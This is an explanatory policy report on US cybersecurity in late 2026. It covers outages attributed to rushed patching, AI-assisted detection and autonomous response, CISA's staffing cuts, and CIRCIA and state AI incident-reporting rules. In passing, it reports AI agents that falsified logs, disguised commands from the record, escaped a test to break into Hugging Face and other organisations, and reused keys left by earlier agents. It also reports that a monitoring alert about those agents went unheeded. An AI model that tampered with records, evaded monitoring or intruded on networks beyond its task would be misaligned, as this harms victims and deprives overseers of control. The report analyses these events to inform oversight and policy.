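Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the argument on 17 November, saying that AI was finding flaws across huge numbers of systems and that companies and agencies were under pressure to patch them "immediately, often all at once". Walkinshaw told the House hearing that everyone was "frantically patching systems". Jim Himes of Connecticut, Warner's counterpart in the House, was more careful, saying that the faster pace could cause more frequent outages.

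Starks's headline overstates these statements by describing a mounting consensus. Clayton did say that advances in computing were increasing the rate of patching and upgrading. The administration's witnesses repeatedly named patching as a cause of the outages, but they did not say that AI had found the flaws. DiMolfetta describes their explanation as routine maintenance and patching, which conflicts with the idea of a rush.

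The most direct support comes from a Washington Sun report that Starks summarizes. According to the report, industry and government officials said in Capitol Hill briefings that patching in response to AI-discovered flaws was the cause of the outages. People in such briefings may have seen evidence that the public has not. However, the public receives the claim third hand, and Starks's summary does not link it to particular outages.

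Blaming a given outage on AI-found flaws requires three separate facts. The published evidence rarely supplies more than the first.

| Outage | Did a change to the system set it off? | Was the change a security patch? | Did AI find the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Partly: a July update failed under unusual load | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| FAA ground stop | Probably: L3Harris was installing a router | No public sign of it | No public evidence |
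| JPMorgan Chase | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Apple | No cause given | No cause given | No cause given |
| NSA | Probably: it happened during scheduled maintenance | Plausibly: officials cited patching for the outages in general | Not stated by the witnesses |

The NSA outage is therefore the only one with real, though incomplete, evidence for the third explanation. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he was better placed to know about that network than about a bank's. But the agency itself cited only "maintenance", and the weeks of earlier instability suggest that a single hurried patch was not the only cause.

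The explanation is conjecture for the other four. It fits the ground stop poorly because installing a router is different from patching software, although CBS News's sources mentioned a network update. Microsoft installed its defective update in July, so a rush in November could not have caused the defect, though a rush in July might have. Microsoft could say whether it shortened its tests that month.

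### Why small risks add up

A large organisation can be careful with every change and still suffer regular outages if it makes enough of them. In an invented example, a company makes 1,400 changes in a month, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, independently of the others. The chance that none of them causes an outage is 0.999 to the power of 1,400, or about 25%, so the chance of at least one outage that month is about 75%.

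With 140 changes, the chance would be about 13%. To keep it at 13% while making ten times as many changes, the company would have to cut the failure rate per change tenfold, to 0.01%. That would be hard even with more time for testing, let alone less.

Real changes are not independent. One patch can close dozens of flaws, which reduces the number of installations but makes it harder to tell which alteration caused a failure. Two patches that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. Microsoft's outage required a defective update, a shortage of servers and a surge in traffic, and testing any one of these alone would not have predicted it. The 0.1% is also invented, and the true figure will vary enormously between a phone app and an air traffic control network. Even so, more changes will bring more outages unless the changes also become safer.

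### How fast to patch

Himes accepted that patching might cause outages but called the "breakneck pace" vital to the security of all computer systems. The case for speed is that attackers can exploit a flaw until it is patched, and publishing a patch helps them find the flaw. An outage of a few hours usually does less harm than an intruder who stays for months, and the organisation at least knows about the outage.

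Staged patching is the usual compromise. An organisation installs a patch on a small share of its machines, perhaps 1%, and watches them for a day or two. If nothing goes wrong, it moves on to 10%, and then to the rest. A patch that crashes computers immediately will affect only a few of them. However, the last machines stay vulnerable for longer, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime.

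The November outages show two limits of this method. First, staging catches only defects that appear soon after installation. Microsoft's did not appear for more than three months, and no sensible organisation would hold every patch at 1% of its machines for that long. Second, starting small limits the damage only if a failure in the first group cannot spread to the others. In the ground stop, L3Harris was installing a new router at one site, which is about as small a first stage as a network can have, but the disruption reached 17 centres.

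Faster recovery might have helped Microsoft more than a slower rollout. The company could have tested on its newest machines, kept a quick way to undo older changes, or designed the gateway to turn away some traffic when overloaded, so that a failing server did not pass its whole load to the next. These measures also work against unanticipated faults.

A third approach is to start with the flaws that attackers are already exploiting and take more time over the rest. Attackers use only a small share of known vulnerabilities, and CISA keeps a public list of the ones it knows are being exploited. If 2% of the 1,400 changes in the invented example closed such flaws, the company would have 28 urgent changes. Making those quickly would carry a risk of about 3%, and its technicians could test the other 1,372 properly.

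The weakness of relying on the list alone is that a flaw usually gets on to it only after somebody has been attacked. A capable government that uses a flaw sparingly may keep it off the list for a long time. AI makes the problem worse because it can help an attacker turn a newly published patch into a working attack, so a flaw that nobody is exploiting may become dangerous within two days.

A rough cost comparison can help an organisation decide whether to test a patch before installing it. Suppose that installing the patch today carries a 1% chance of an outage costing $500,000, and that three days of testing would cut the chance to 0.1%. Testing would then save an expected $4,500. If a break-in would cost $10 million, testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during those three days is below 0.045%, or about one in 2,200. The chance is probably higher if criminals are using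 the flaw against servers exposed to the internet, and the organisation should then patch at once. It may well be lower if the flaw is in an internal system that few people can reach.

The right amount of testing depends on how much harm an outage would do. Operators of air traffic control networks, like those of water plants, should generally test for longer and restrict access to the vulnerable equipment in the meantime. Email providers can accept more risk, though after 12 November fewer people may think they can do without email for a day.

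### What officials proposed

Himes wanted organisations to be better prepared for disruption from internal errors and outside attacks, but he was vague about who should do what. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, asked the administration to brief members of both chambers on the Microsoft, FAA and NSA failures.

Walkinshaw and members of both parties pressed Mullin about the cuts at CISA. Mullin answered that new technology allowed the agency to meet its mission, but he did not say what the technology was and had no news about hiring. More staff would help CISA advise small operators on which patches matter most, but it is less clear that they would have prevented any of the November outages. CISA does not test Microsoft's updates, and it could not have known that a router in Arkansas was about to flood the FAA's network.

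Another option is for banks to give advance notice of major upgrades. A bank planning to replace an important system would tell other banks and its regulators, who could then put extra staff on duty, postpone their own changes or warn customers. This would address Warner's concern that organisations patch at the same moment. If a planned change caused Chase's failure, notice might also have saved other banks some time looking for faults in their own systems.

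A shared timetable of upgrades would tell attackers when systems will be fragile and staff busy. The officials had seen no sign of adversaries exploiting that time in November, but a timetable would make it easier. Restricting the notice to regulators and close partners would reduce the risk but not remove it, because intruders also read regulators' email. Urgent patches cannot wait for a notice period. If organisations had to announce every change, the important notices would be lost among thousands of trivial ones, so a rule requiring notice would need a sensible definition of "major". Such a rule might well have missed Microsoft's July update, which caused no trouble when the company installed it. Whether organisations should have to report outages afterwards is a separate question.

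The FAA's preferred solution is to replace old equipment, which can fail under modest loads, as the ground stop showed. But replacing it takes years and involves thousands of changes, each of which can go wrong. New equipment also has faults, and the defect that brought down Microsoft 365 was worst on the newest servers.

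## Detecting and containing an attack

In the first minutes of an outage, engineers often cannot tell whether a fault or an intruder caused it. Federal officials had up to six days to study the November failures before they told Congress, as DiMolfetta reports, that maintenance and patching were to blame. Staff on duty have to decide much sooner, because an intruder can keep stealing passwords and moving between machines during the investigation.

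Defenders record activity, raise an alert when something looks wrong, decide whether the alert is real, isolate the affected systems, remove the intruder and restore service, roughly in that order. In large organisations, most of this is done by a security operations centre, a team that watches the network around the clock. The steps overlap, and staff often have to go back a step when they find the intruder has reached further than they thought.

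### From the first record to the restored service

Investigators can only examine what the systems recorded in their logs, which are running lists of events such as logins, commands and file transfers. A year before the December hearing, another executive from Sam Rubin's employer, Palo Alto Networks, testified to the House Financial Services Committee. *Written Testimony of Wendi Whitmore* (Whitmore, 2025) reports that the average large company's security centre takes in data from 83 security products made by 29 suppliers. One intrusion may therefore leave a strange login in one log and a large file transfer in another, and AI can help staff connect the two. AI can also help an intruder falsify the logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did in trials in July. Immediately copying every entry to a separate computer makes later tampering harder, though it cannot correct an entry that was false from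 the start. Poor records often become a problem only weeks after an attack, when nobody can establish when the intruder got in or what they took.

Older tools raise an alert when activity matches a known attack pattern. Newer ones learn what is normal for each user and machine and flag departures from it. This can catch new kinds of attack, but it also flags harmless activity, such as an accountant working late once a quarter. Attackers use AI to get past both kinds of tool, which was the purpose of the malware laboratory that GAO describes. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that used an agent against Asian technology companies. The agent mapped its target and switched between tools according to its own reasoning, so its behaviour could differ from one victim to the next, and a list of known patterns would be less useful for detecting it.

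Most of the trouble seems to come at the next step, when somebody has to decide whether an alert is real. According to Whitmore, 75% of breaches left logs that should have exposed the odd behaviour, but nobody acted on them. Teams take nearly six days on average to resolve an alert about a cloud breach. An AI model can look up whose account is involved, where that person usually logs in and what else the machine has done, and write a summary in seconds. But an attacker can use AI to produce decoys just as easily. Investigators tend to discover these failures afterwards, when they find a genuine alert that somebody closed, or one that staff understood fairly well but did not act on, like OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

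Isolating a system can mean cutting a computer off from the network, suspending an account or blocking an internet address. Speed matters most at this step. Whitmore said that Palo Alto Networks' research had shown AI agents completing a ransomware attack, including the theft of data, in about 25 minutes, when it once took days. An attacker with many agents can also work on many machines at once, so staff who isolate machines one by one may never catch up. Staff learn that isolation has failed when the intruder turns up on a machine they thought was clean. They can also cause an outage themselves by cutting off something that customers need.

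Removing the intruder means finding everything they left behind, such as new accounts, stolen passwords and hidden programs. Once staff find a trace on one machine, an AI model can help by searching for similar traces on all the others, but it cannot establish for certain that nothing remains. Defenders usually learn that they missed something when the intruder comes back, as agents did at OpenAI on 19 July with keys and code that earlier agents had left on a server.

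AI probably changes restoration least. Staff need a working backup from before the intruder arrived, and they can't choose one without knowing when that was, so weak logs cause problems at this stage too. A model can help rebuild and test settings, but it cannot recreate data that nobody saved. An intruder's AI agent could also find and destroy the backups before anyone notices. Customers can easily see a failed restoration, unlike a missed alert, because the service returns and then stops again.

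### The case for autonomous response

At the 2 December hearing, Rubin asked Congress to help security teams "use AI to drive autonomous detection and response". White reports that Rubin saw growing awareness of such tools but thought too few organisations had adopted them.

Whitmore had given the committee figures to support the same argument. On an average day, Palo Alto Networks' network produces 90 billion events, which its software reduces to 26,000 alerts and then to one incident that a person has to investigate. One customer, a company that runs financial market systems, cut its average response time from 24 hours to 14 minutes.

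Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, made a similar case in June, saying that the industry's standards are based on human response times and are no longer sufficient. Google proposes a continuous loop of four stages. AI agents first attack the organisation's own network in simulation to find which weaknesses an outsider could reach. Other tools rank the weaknesses, and a coding agent then writes, tests and applies patches. In the last stage, agents watch the live systems, investigate suspicious behaviour and respond to intrusions. Joyce said this is necessary because scanning code before release cannot block an attack that uses an unknown flaw. The patching stage looks riskier after Microsoft's outage in November.

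Both companies sell these tools. Palo Alto Networks has more than 30 AI-driven products, and Whitmore asked financial regulators to recognise AI-driven security platforms as a "best practice", which would give banks a strong reason to buy one. The company chose which customer results to present, and it did not compare them with results from similar customers without the product.

The company's figures are also hard to interpret. In 2023, when Rubin testified to another House committee, Palo Alto Networks (2023) said it reduced 36 billion daily events to eight incidents. By 2025 it was reducing 90 billion to one, so the share of events that became incidents had fallen twentyfold. The software may have become much better at dismissing harmless events, or it may have become more likely to dismiss any event, including a real attack. To tell the difference, a buyer would need to know how many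 attacks it missed, which the figures don't include.

Rubin's point about speed holds despite these doubts. If an attack can take 25 minutes and a team takes days to resolve an alert, hiring a few more analysts will not make the team fast enough. How much authority to give the software depends on how often it is wrong.

### What GAO found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined that problem in *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO-27-108458), published on 20 November, less than two weeks before the hearing. Its staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people from government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. These methods are good for gathering informed opinion about a fast-moving field, but GAO did not test the tools against real attacks.

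The testimony's two examples of attacks from 2026, the malware laboratory and the campaign that used stolen passwords, come from industry reporting. Even the government's independent auditor depends on security companies for much of what it knows about attackers.

GAO notes that defenders have used some forms of AI for decades. Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, can also search large amounts of network data quickly, find vulnerabilities in source code, and adjust scans as new flaws and network conditions become known. The experts worried mostly about generative AI. They mentioned poor data, privacy, cost, a shortage of skilled people, and the difficulty of fitting new tools to old systems. An AI tool can also give attackers another target.

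Rubin's advice is hard to weigh, mainly because there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing how well generative AI attacks or defends. A hospital choosing between two products has little evidence beyond the sellers' own numbers.

GAO set out 16 policy options under four goals.

| Goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Better guidance and practice | Harmonise security requirements; share more information about threats; close gaps in AI-related privacy; apply basic security practices more widely |
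| More research | Study how to adopt AI safely; improve ways of identifying AI agents and managing their access; expand environments for testing AI |
| Control of AI tools throughout their use | Keep a predictable fallback for critical functions; require human authorisation for consequential actions that AI starts; match purchasing checks to risk; validate output before and during use; check that tools are worth their cost; give a senior official responsibility for privacy risks; restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it is certified |
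| A stronger workforce | Maintain current security skills; build expertise in AI |

GAO calls the list a menu and does not rank the options, so Congress has to choose among them. The choice is hard because some options work against the reason for buying the tools. For example, human authorisation makes an automated defence safer but slower.

### Why most alerts are false

A very accurate detector can still be dangerous to put in charge. Suppose an organisation's systems record 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

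On an average day, the detector will flag 9.9 of the 10 hostile events and 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Staff receive roughly 1,010 alerts, and about 1% of them are real. The detector is working as specified, but harmless events outnumber hostile ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a 0.1% error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing the day's alerts takes 168 hours, or a full shift for 21 people. An organisation with three analysts will leave most of the alerts unread, which may help explain Whitmore's finding about ignored logs.

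Automatically isolating a computer at every alert would save labour, but the software would do so needlessly about 1,000 times a day. A company with 5,000 computers could lose the use of a fifth of them within a day.

Catching more attacks would barely help, because a detector that caught all 10 hostile events would add only one real alert every ten days. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold, to one in every 100,000 harmless events. Commercial systems can raise far fewer alerts per event than the invented one. Palo Alto Networks reports only one for every 3.5 million events, though it needs a rate that low because it handles 90 billion events a day.

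A second check is often more practical. If another tool examines the 1,010 alerts, keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 9.4 real alerts and 10 false ones remain. However, one more hostile event is missed about every two days. The calculation assumes that the second tool makes different mistakes from the first, but two AI models trained on similar data may well misclassify the same events.

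Intruders usually produce more than one event. A defender can miss a suspicious login and still notice the intruder copying files an hour later, so missing one event in a hundred may mean missing a smaller share of attacks. The software could raise fewer false alarms by waiting for several suspicious events on the same machine before it acts, but an attacker who needs only 25 minutes could finish before then.

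### When should a person approve a shutdown?

The strongest reason for defensive software to get a person's approval before shutting down a system is that a mistaken shutdown can do more harm than the attack. Cutting off a hospital's records or a treatment plant's pumps is disruptive whether an intruder or the organisation's own software does it. An attacker who knows that a company's defences act automatically could also stage a fake attack to make the company disconnect itself. Generative AI can also respond differently to the same input, so a successful test is weaker evidence of how it will behave later than it would be for a tool that follows fixed rules.

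But a human approver may be a weak safeguard. Someone who has seen a hundred false alarms for each real one may start clicking through them without reading. People had the final say at OpenAI, and on 19 July they began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert. An approval rule also requires someone to be available, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday.

If 1% of alerts are real, isolating a machine automatically makes sense only if stopping a real attack early saves about 100 times the cost of a needless interruption. For an office laptop, an interruption might cost $100 in lost work, so early action would have to save at least $10,000. That is plausible, since an intruder on one laptop can soon reach others. For a server that an entire hospital uses, an interruption might cost $500,000, so early action would have to save $50 million. With the second check in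 place, early action has to save only slightly more than the cost of one interruption, so it becomes reasonable to protect more systems automatically.

How easily staff can undo the action matters too. Software could isolate a laptop or suspend an account at once, and an analyst could confirm or reverse the action within a few minutes. For shared servers and machines that run physical equipment, a person should usually approve the action first. This is close to GAO's option of human authorisation for "consequential" actions, though that word needs a definition. Suspending an account normally isn't consequential, but it is when no other account can restart a pump.

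Rubin's call for autonomous response and GAO's proposed fallback are both compatible with such an arrangement. The fallback could be simple rule-based tools or manual procedures that staff use if the AI fails or behaves unexpectedly. Staff can only fall back on manual procedures they still practise, which is a good argument for GAO's option of maintaining current skills.

### Who defends those who cannot defend themselves?

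All of this assumes an organisation with analysts. A small utility with 10,000 events a day, one-hundredth of the number in the example, would get about 10 alerts a day from the same detector, with one real alert every ten days. At ten minutes each, checking the alerts would take an hour and 40 minutes a day from staff who already have other jobs.

White reports that Leiserson wanted government to stand in for organisations like this. The people who lose their water or ambulance service are a stronger reason for public help than the operators' small budgets, because they did not choose the utility's security and usually cannot switch suppliers. A shared monitoring centre could handle alerts for hundreds of small operators, and its analysts would see real attacks often enough to recognise them. The analysts would also need to know each operator's equipment well enough to avoid isolating the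 wrong machine, and intruders would have good reason to attack the centre itself. White also reports that Morgan Plummer recommended giving government agencies more access to AI security tools. This would help only if the agencies had people to use them.

The administration has emphasized basic security practices. At a conference in September, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said AI had "dragged to the surface problems that have been latent" for decades rather than created new ones. Jason Bilnoski, an FBI official, said the solutions were not new either. Nick Andersen of CISA warned that neglect of the fundamentals required "very serious, very significant changes in quick succession" (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

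Good evidence supports this view, including GAO's case of the low-skilled attacker with stolen passwords. The witnesses who called in June for better basic security at the state and local level saw it as a way to get the most from AI defences, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). Basic measures also leave fewer attacks for a detector to catch. However, they still need people to carry them out, and they are less effective against an exploit for an unknown flaw, such as the one criminals developed with AI before Google intervened.

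CISA is the federal agency best placed to help, and it has been shrinking. Nearly 1,000 people, about a third of its staff, were no longer in active service by mid-2025, according to press reports cited in an August letter to GAO from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026). Sen. Warner's office says in *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026) that most were senior career officials. Both offices belong to Democrats who oppose the cuts, but press reports agree on the scale. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) adds that CISA has less capacity for threat hunting. This means searching a network for intruders who have not set off an alert, and an organisation has few other ways to find them.

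President Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million more from CISA and as many as 766 full-time posts. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) describes the job cuts as another quarter of the staff. A quarter of the roughly 2,000 people who remained would be about 500, so the 766 probably includes posts that were already empty. Axios quotes a person familiar with Trump's thinking who traced his hostility toward the agency to a former director's statement that the 2020 election had been exceptionally secure, which is unrelated to how well CISA protects water plants.

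The administration has partly changed course. In March Andersen announced a plan to hire more than 300 people, about a third of the number lost. New recruits will take time to become useful, particularly if the people who would have trained them have left.

The leadership was also unsettled in November, when both Andersen and the national cyber director, Jay Clayton, were in acting roles. Trump's nominee to lead CISA, Michael LoSapio, is chief information security officer at the data analytics company Palantir. At a Senate confirmation hearing on 19 November, LoSapio said that CISA's "sole purpose" was to provide resources and information to state, local and private defenders, but he gave only general answers about how to restore its ability to do so, according to Geller (2026), in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire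 Democrat who questioned him, will chair the committee in the next session of Congress.

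## Reporting an incident: who must be told and when

CISA can warn other organisations about an attack only if someone reports it to the agency. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), only federal civilian agencies had to do so in November 2026. Other organisations, including grocery chains and AI companies, could choose whether to tell CISA, though some had to report to other regulators or to a state.

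### Reporting a flaw and reporting an attack

On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in the software on its package server. This vulnerability disclosure allowed JFrog to start protecting its other customers. Incident reporting would have meant telling outsiders that agents had taken over the server, and no published account shows that OpenAI did this at the time. Hugging Face, which the agents attacked five days later, therefore had no warning.

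People who find a software flaw usually keep it quiet until a patch is ready, because early publication helps attackers. An incident report is more useful the sooner it arrives, because other organisations need to know what to look for while the attacker is still active. A 72-hour limit makes sense for incidents but could do harm if it forced companies to publish unpatched flaws.

When an attacker uses an unknown flaw, a useful incident report has to describe it, so an agency that collects these reports will hold details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. After the federal breaches of November, companies may reasonably ask how well the government would protect those details.

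### What CIRCIA would require

Congress passed CIRCIA, the incident-reporting act that Leiserson wants in force, in March 2022. The act sets the deadlines, but CISA has to write a rule defining which organisations and incidents the act covers.

*US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) describes the draft rule that CISA published in April 2024. The rule covers organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, health care and information technology, if they are too big to count as small businesses under federal standards. It also covers smaller organisations that meet a test for their sector. Several of these tests have thresholds of their own, such as a water system having to serve more than 3,300 people, although Poireault writes that the tests apply regardless of size. About 316,000 organisations would have to comply.

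Only a "substantial" incident must be reported. The draft defines this as a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in an organisation's systems, a serious effect on the safety of its operations, or an interruption to its business or services. Unauthorised access through a cloud provider, another supplier or a compromised software product also counts. Blocked attacks and unexploited flaws do not.

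An organisation must report a covered incident within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes the incident occurred. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was otherwise too minor to report. It must also send CISA important new information as it emerges, and the draft requires it to keep logs and other records for two years.

If an organisation does not report an incident, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and refer the matter to the Justice Department. The public cannot obtain a submitted report under freedom of information law, and regulators cannot use it as evidence against the organisation that filed it. But Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that these protections do not cover the underlying incident or answers that CISA obtains by subpoena.

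None of this was in force at the time of the December hearing. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, then targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and Mascellino found it still pending on 10 November. The review would normally end within 90 days, by 30 December, but the White House can extend it. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, describes the review as industry's last opportunity to influence the text. The reporting deadlines are fixed, as Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) points out, so any late lobbying will probably concern who has to report and which incidents count.

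### Leiserson's soda straw and the objections

Leiserson's "soda straw" remark was a complaint about this delay. If every company attacked by the same intruder had to report to CISA within 72 hours, an analyst could spot the pattern and warn the next likely victims.

CISA makes a similar argument. On 9 November it introduced a more detailed incident report form, which it said would help it connect activity that looked like separate incidents. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told companies that what one organization detects helps protect others. The form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider. AI is not among the categories Mascellino lists, so even if every incident were reported, the reports might not show how often attackers use it.

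The most common objection is duplication. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a utility may owe several federal agencies a report on the same incident, each with its own deadline and definition. Nearly a quarter of the organisations covered by CISA's draft, about 72,000, are defence contractors that already report to the Pentagon. Other federal contractors will soon have to report breaches of sensitive government data within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

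Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The act excuses an organisation from a second report if it has already given another agency substantially the same information within a similar timeframe. However, CISA and that agency must first agree to share the reports, so how much duplicate reporting the act prevents depends on how many agreements CISA signs.

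Many commenters also asked for a narrower rule that required less work. In its 2024 draft, CISA estimated that the rule would cost industry about $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $400 a year for each of the 316,000 organisations. That is modest for a hospital chain, but the average is a little misleading because most organisations will rarely report anything, while one under attack may have to take its best engineer off the repair to answer questions.

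CISA may also struggle to read all the reports, let alone connect them, because it has lost a third of its staff. In the draft, it expected about 210,000 reports over the 11 years, or more than 50 a day. Leiserson's argument depends on having both the rule and people to use the reports.

In the meantime, CISA depends on companies to share information voluntarily. A separate law protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If it lapses before CIRCIA takes effect, companies will have less reason to share information and still won't be required to report incidents.

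### A ransom payment, hour by hour

In this invented example, a company runs a 300-bed hospital and CISA's rule has taken effect as drafted.

| Time | Event | Duty to CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 23:10 | An intruder logs in with a stolen password | None, because nobody at the company knows |
| Monday 06:40 | Software flags a server that is copying patient records | None yet, while an analyst checks the alert |
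| Monday 09:15 | Files lock and a ransom note appears | The 72-hour limit starts |
| Tuesday 16:00 | The company pays the ransom | The 24-hour limit starts |
| Wednesday 16:00 | Engineers are restoring the records | Ransom report due |
| Thursday 09:15 | Most wards have their records back | Incident report due |

The company has to report the payment before it has to report the attack. The act lets it cover both in one report, which would meet both deadlines if filed by 16:00 on Wednesday. By then, almost 89 hours will have passed since the intruder got in, too late for the report to help this hospital much, though it could still help the next hospital attacked.

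If the company files its incident report on Thursday morning and pays the ransom at 10:00 on Friday, it must send CISA a ransom report by 10:00 on Saturday. Attackers often set payment deadlines, so they partly control when this report is due.

The 72 hours start when the company "reasonably believes" that an incident has happened, which is the hardest moment to judge. CISA said in its draft that a preliminary check should take hours, not days. But if the analyst had dismissed the 06:40 alert and the intruder had taken the records unnoticed, the 72 hours might never have started. The limit gives a careless organisation no reason to look harder, and may even reward one that prefers not to know about an incident.

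The hospital also has duties under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which allows up to 60 days to notify patients whose records the intruder took. That duty was in force in December 2026, but the two duties to report to CISA were not, so the hospital could have paid a criminal group on Tuesday without ever telling the agency.

### What AI developers have to report

CIRCIA requires reports from the victims of attacks. State AI laws require them from the companies whose models do something dangerous.

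Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The statute defines the term narrowly. It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, but both count only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater risk of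 catastrophe.

The Hugging Face break-in probably does not meet the first two definitions, since no account mentions injuries or damage on that scale. Whether the deception clause applies is less clear. Some agents disguised their commands in the record, and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. But METR found that the agents had an automated scorer in mind, and its examples were small trials. If the clause did apply, and the 15 days began when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. The law keeps these reports out of public records, so outsiders might not know whether OpenAI filed one.

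California will have to settle such questions as it applies the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts this at the short end of the deadlines it compares. A shorter deadline would matter most for early warnings. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the agents on 27 June. A 72-hour deadline counted from then would have fallen on 30 June, well before the attack on Hugging Face, while a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside. Neither deadline helps if the law does not count an escape as an incident until it has hurt someone.

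Leiserson's organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), also argued that the definitions of terms such as "critical safety incident" determine whether a law is enforceable. It compared the phrase with CIRCIA, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

One of several proposals in Congress is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released in outline on 19 November. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations. The announcement gives no deadline for the reports. According to a notice carried by Targeted News Service, the sponsors published draft text on 2 December, the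 day of the House hearing.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a narrower House bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require certain developers to report incidents to the secretary of commerce. A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would combine reporting with a way to slow down or shut off a model, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, published by his office.

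The proposals differ on state law. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so California and New York could keep stricter rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have restricted state laws for three years. Developers would find one national rule simpler, but until Congress passes one, only state laws specifically require AI companies to report incidents.

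### Which duties applied in 2026

The duties that applied to this year's events varied more with the type of victim than with the seriousness of the event.

| Event | Duty at the time | Who did not have to be told |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into Hugging Face and other organisations | California's 15-day limit, if the event met the definition | CISA; the victims, under California's AI law |
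| Breaches at FinCEN and other civilian agencies | Report to CISA; tell Congress within seven days if the incident is major | The public, unless another law protects the stolen data |
| Attack on Braham's water plant | Minnesota's 72-hour limit for public bodies | CISA |
| Intrusion at the Colorado electric cooperative | Notice to customers, if the intruder took certain personal data | CISA |
| Outage at JPMorgan Chase | Notice to the bank's regulator within 36 hours, if serious enough | The public |
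| Microsoft 365 and Apple outages | No general federal duty | CISA and the public |

The largest gap is that neither CIRCIA nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to warn the victim when its AI agent breaks into somebody else's network without being asked, though the developer is often the only one able to do so. Under SB 53, reports go to a state office. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed, so no law aimed at victims could have made them report. Only Anthropic knew, and it told them three days after identifying the incidents.

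Hugging Face voluntarily told the public and the police about the incident. CISA's draft might have covered Hugging Face as an information technology company, depending on its size. OpenAI is a harder case because CIRCIA applies to an organisation that suffers an incident, not one that causes it. The attack on OpenAI's research computers on 19 July might have counted, though lawyers could argue about whether a company's own agents can be intruders.

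FinCEN had to tell CISA about the breach, and CISA was helping with the investigation by 25 November. If the Treasury had concluded on 24 November that the breach was major, Congress should have heard about it by 1 December, the day members raised it with the regulators.

CIRCIA would do less for small water utilities than readers might infer from Leiserson's argument. Braham is well below the threshold of 3,300 people, so CISA's draft would exempt it. The exemption would spare small towns paperwork they have no time for, but it would also hide attacks on the operators least able to defend themselves. Requiring a two-line report by telephone might be better than requiring the full form or nothing.

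### Outages without an attacker

CIRCIA defines a cyber incident as an event that jeopardizes a computer system or its information "without lawful authority". L3Harris had authority to install a router in Arkansas, and Microsoft had authority to update its own servers, so neither would have had to report even with the rule in force.

Banks have a broader duty under a rule that federal regulators adopted in 2021. A bank must notify its main regulator of a serious disruption within 36 hours, and the regulators list a failed system upgrade as an example. Chase may therefore have had to report its outage to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, even though it told customers only of a "technical issue".

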